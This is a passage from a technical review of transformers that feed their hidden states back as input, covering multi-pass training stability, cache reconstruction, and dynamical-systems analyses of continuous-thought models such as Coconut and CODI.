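Wang and colleagues tested what the connection transmits by giving the model texts that stated a fact near the beginning, followed by irrelevant lines and a final colon. They trained a simple classifier to read the fact from the first layer's input at the colon. Without feedback, that input is the embedding of a colon, so the classifier could only guess. With feedback, the classifier was right at least 99.6% of the time on two such tasks. They caution that a model does not necessarily use everything a classifier can read. The feedback does help with some tasks. After instruction tuning, a one-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the connection switched off and 67.9% with it on.

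When the hidden state is fed back, a small change in one top-layer state can reach the next column without changing the chosen token, so it makes sense to measure how a difference grows or shrinks from token to token along a given text. A single vector is still only part of the state, because the earlier columns remain in the cache, which keeps growing.

Predicting vectors is not enough to create this connection. The model in *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) predicts a continuous vector but replaces it with a token's embedding before adding it to the fixed context, so the token bottleneck remains.

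### Repeated passes over a fixed text

Feedback slows training because each position has to wait for the top state of the one before it. Wang and colleagues avoid this wait by running several passes over the same text. The first pass is ordinary. In each later pass, the input at every position combines its token with the top state that the previous pass computed one position to the left, so the model can process all positions in parallel within a pass.

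In "Miles Davis plays the", the second pass gives "the" the first-pass state of "plays", which was computed without feedback. In the third pass, "the" receives a state of "plays" that already includes feedback from "Davis". After four passes, all four positions have exactly the states that token-by-token computation would give. A text of T tokens needs at most T passes, whatever the weights are. The states must therefore eventually stop changing when passes are repeated over a fixed text, apart from rounding, so convergence alone is not evidence that the model has learned an attractor. Training affects how soon the changes stop and how large they become before that.

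Small differences in the training schedule had large effects on the one-billion-parameter models:

| Training tokens | Batches with one, two and three passes | Behaviour over further passes |
|---|---|---|
| **200 billion** | 75%, 25%, 0% | unstable |
| **200 billion** | 75%, 22%, 3% | stable |
| **400 billion** | 75%, 22%, 3% | unstable |
| **400 billion** | 75%, 0%, 25% | stable |

In the first row, the model worked well for the two passes it had been trained on, but further passes made its predictions and hidden states unstable. When 3% of the training batches used three passes, prediction error stayed flat over 30 feedback steps, and the change in the hidden states fell to a small, steady level. The model was still stable after 1,000 passes. Wang and colleagues call this a stable attractor, but the same schedule failed with twice as much training data, so the architecture doesn't guarantee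 stability.

At a position far into the text, passes k and k−1 use the same tokens but start the chain of feedback one token apart, so a small change in state between them means that the starting point has little effect. In the stable models, the difference mostly fades. A similar test, which gives the same tokens to two runs with different internal states, would settle the argument about chaos in standard models.

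With this kind of stability, the path can still keep moving as the model reads or writes new tokens. Consider the rule h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + x(t), where the inputs x alternate between 3 and 0. The state ends up alternating between 4 and 2, so each token step then has a length of 2. The path keeps moving because the inputs keep changing. Yet the gap between two runs with the same inputs but different starting states halves at every token, so the starting state soon has little effect.

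Another experiment shows how quickly the full-bandwidth transformer forgets. Wang and colleagues generated four answers, averaging 420 tokens, with feedback, then tried to rebuild the cache from the text in parallel. Three passes reproduced the keys and values with an error of about 1.2%. Even a single pass that used the recorded top-layer states had an error of about 1%, because parallel and token-by-token runs round differently. If the answers had depended on a long calculation carried only by the feedback, three passes should have failed to reproduce it. The feedback therefore seems to matter mostly over a few tokens, while attention to the cache provides the longer memory.

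When a model feeds its hidden state back during generation, an ordinary teacher-forced pass over the finished answer does not reproduce the original hidden-state trajectory, because it leaves out the feedback.

### Reasoning without tokens

Continuous-thought models stop choosing tokens during part of their reasoning. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built the original one, Coconut, from GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After a marker that opens the hidden reasoning, Coconut feeds its last top-layer state directly back in as the next input. It repeats this for a set number of steps, then returns to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues trained it in stages, first on written solutions, then with the first written step replaced by continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on.

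No new text arrives during these steps. The process is deterministic, and a small difference passes smoothly from one thought to the next, so finite-time exponents are well defined. These exponents describe a connection that a standard model lacks.

A single thought is still not the full state. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general rule

h(t) = F( prompt, e(1), …, e(t) ),  e(t+1) = g( h(t) ),

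where the e's are the continuous inputs and g may be a learned function or may leave h(t) unchanged. Each thought depends on the prompt and all earlier thoughts. Even if two successive thoughts were identical, the next one could differ, because the context has grown. By contrast, the loop that Jones studied keeps only the newest vector and a fixed prompt, which is why strict claims about attracting orbits were possible there.

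CODI, a successor from 2025, learns from a model that writes out its reasoning. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), its training aligns the hidden states at particular steps with those of the written version. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared CODI and Coconut on 8,792 GSM8K problems, with six thoughts for each. They describe CODI as a stable attractor and Coconut as an unstable, expanding system. One of their main measures, a substitute for the Lyapunov exponent, is

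λ(t) = ln( ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖ ),

where z(t) is the t-th thought. It was negative throughout for CODI, but for Coconut it had a sharp positive peak at the third step.

This measure compares successive steps in one run, whereas a Lyapunov exponent compares two runs, so the two can disagree completely. If a rule adds 1, then 2, then 4 to any starting number, the steps double and λ is about 0.69, but two runs that start 0.1 apart stay 0.1 apart. The measure can also miss chaos. When it is averaged over many steps, all the step lengths cancel except the first and last, so the average approaches zero for a typical chaotic path that stays within bounds. Coconut's peak may simply reflect the unusually short step just before it, which makes the next ratio large. Duraipandian and colleagues also added noise to the inputs and measured how far the thoughts moved from those of a clean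 run, which is closer to the standard definition of a Lyapunov exponent.

Their other evidence for expansion is that Coconut's thoughts start close together and spread out over the six steps. But the plot combines thousands of different problems. The states for these problems have to separate to lead to different answers, even if a small disturbance to any one state would fade.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes nearly the opposite claim about this type of model. It assumes that the thoughts converge to a fixed point or enter an attracting set, and supports this with a two-dimensional plot of six thoughts moving closer together. Six points are too few to distinguish convergence from a temporary slowdown. Running the models for a hundred thoughts or more would be a better test, as it was for looped models, although a model trained to stop after six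 might behave differently after that.
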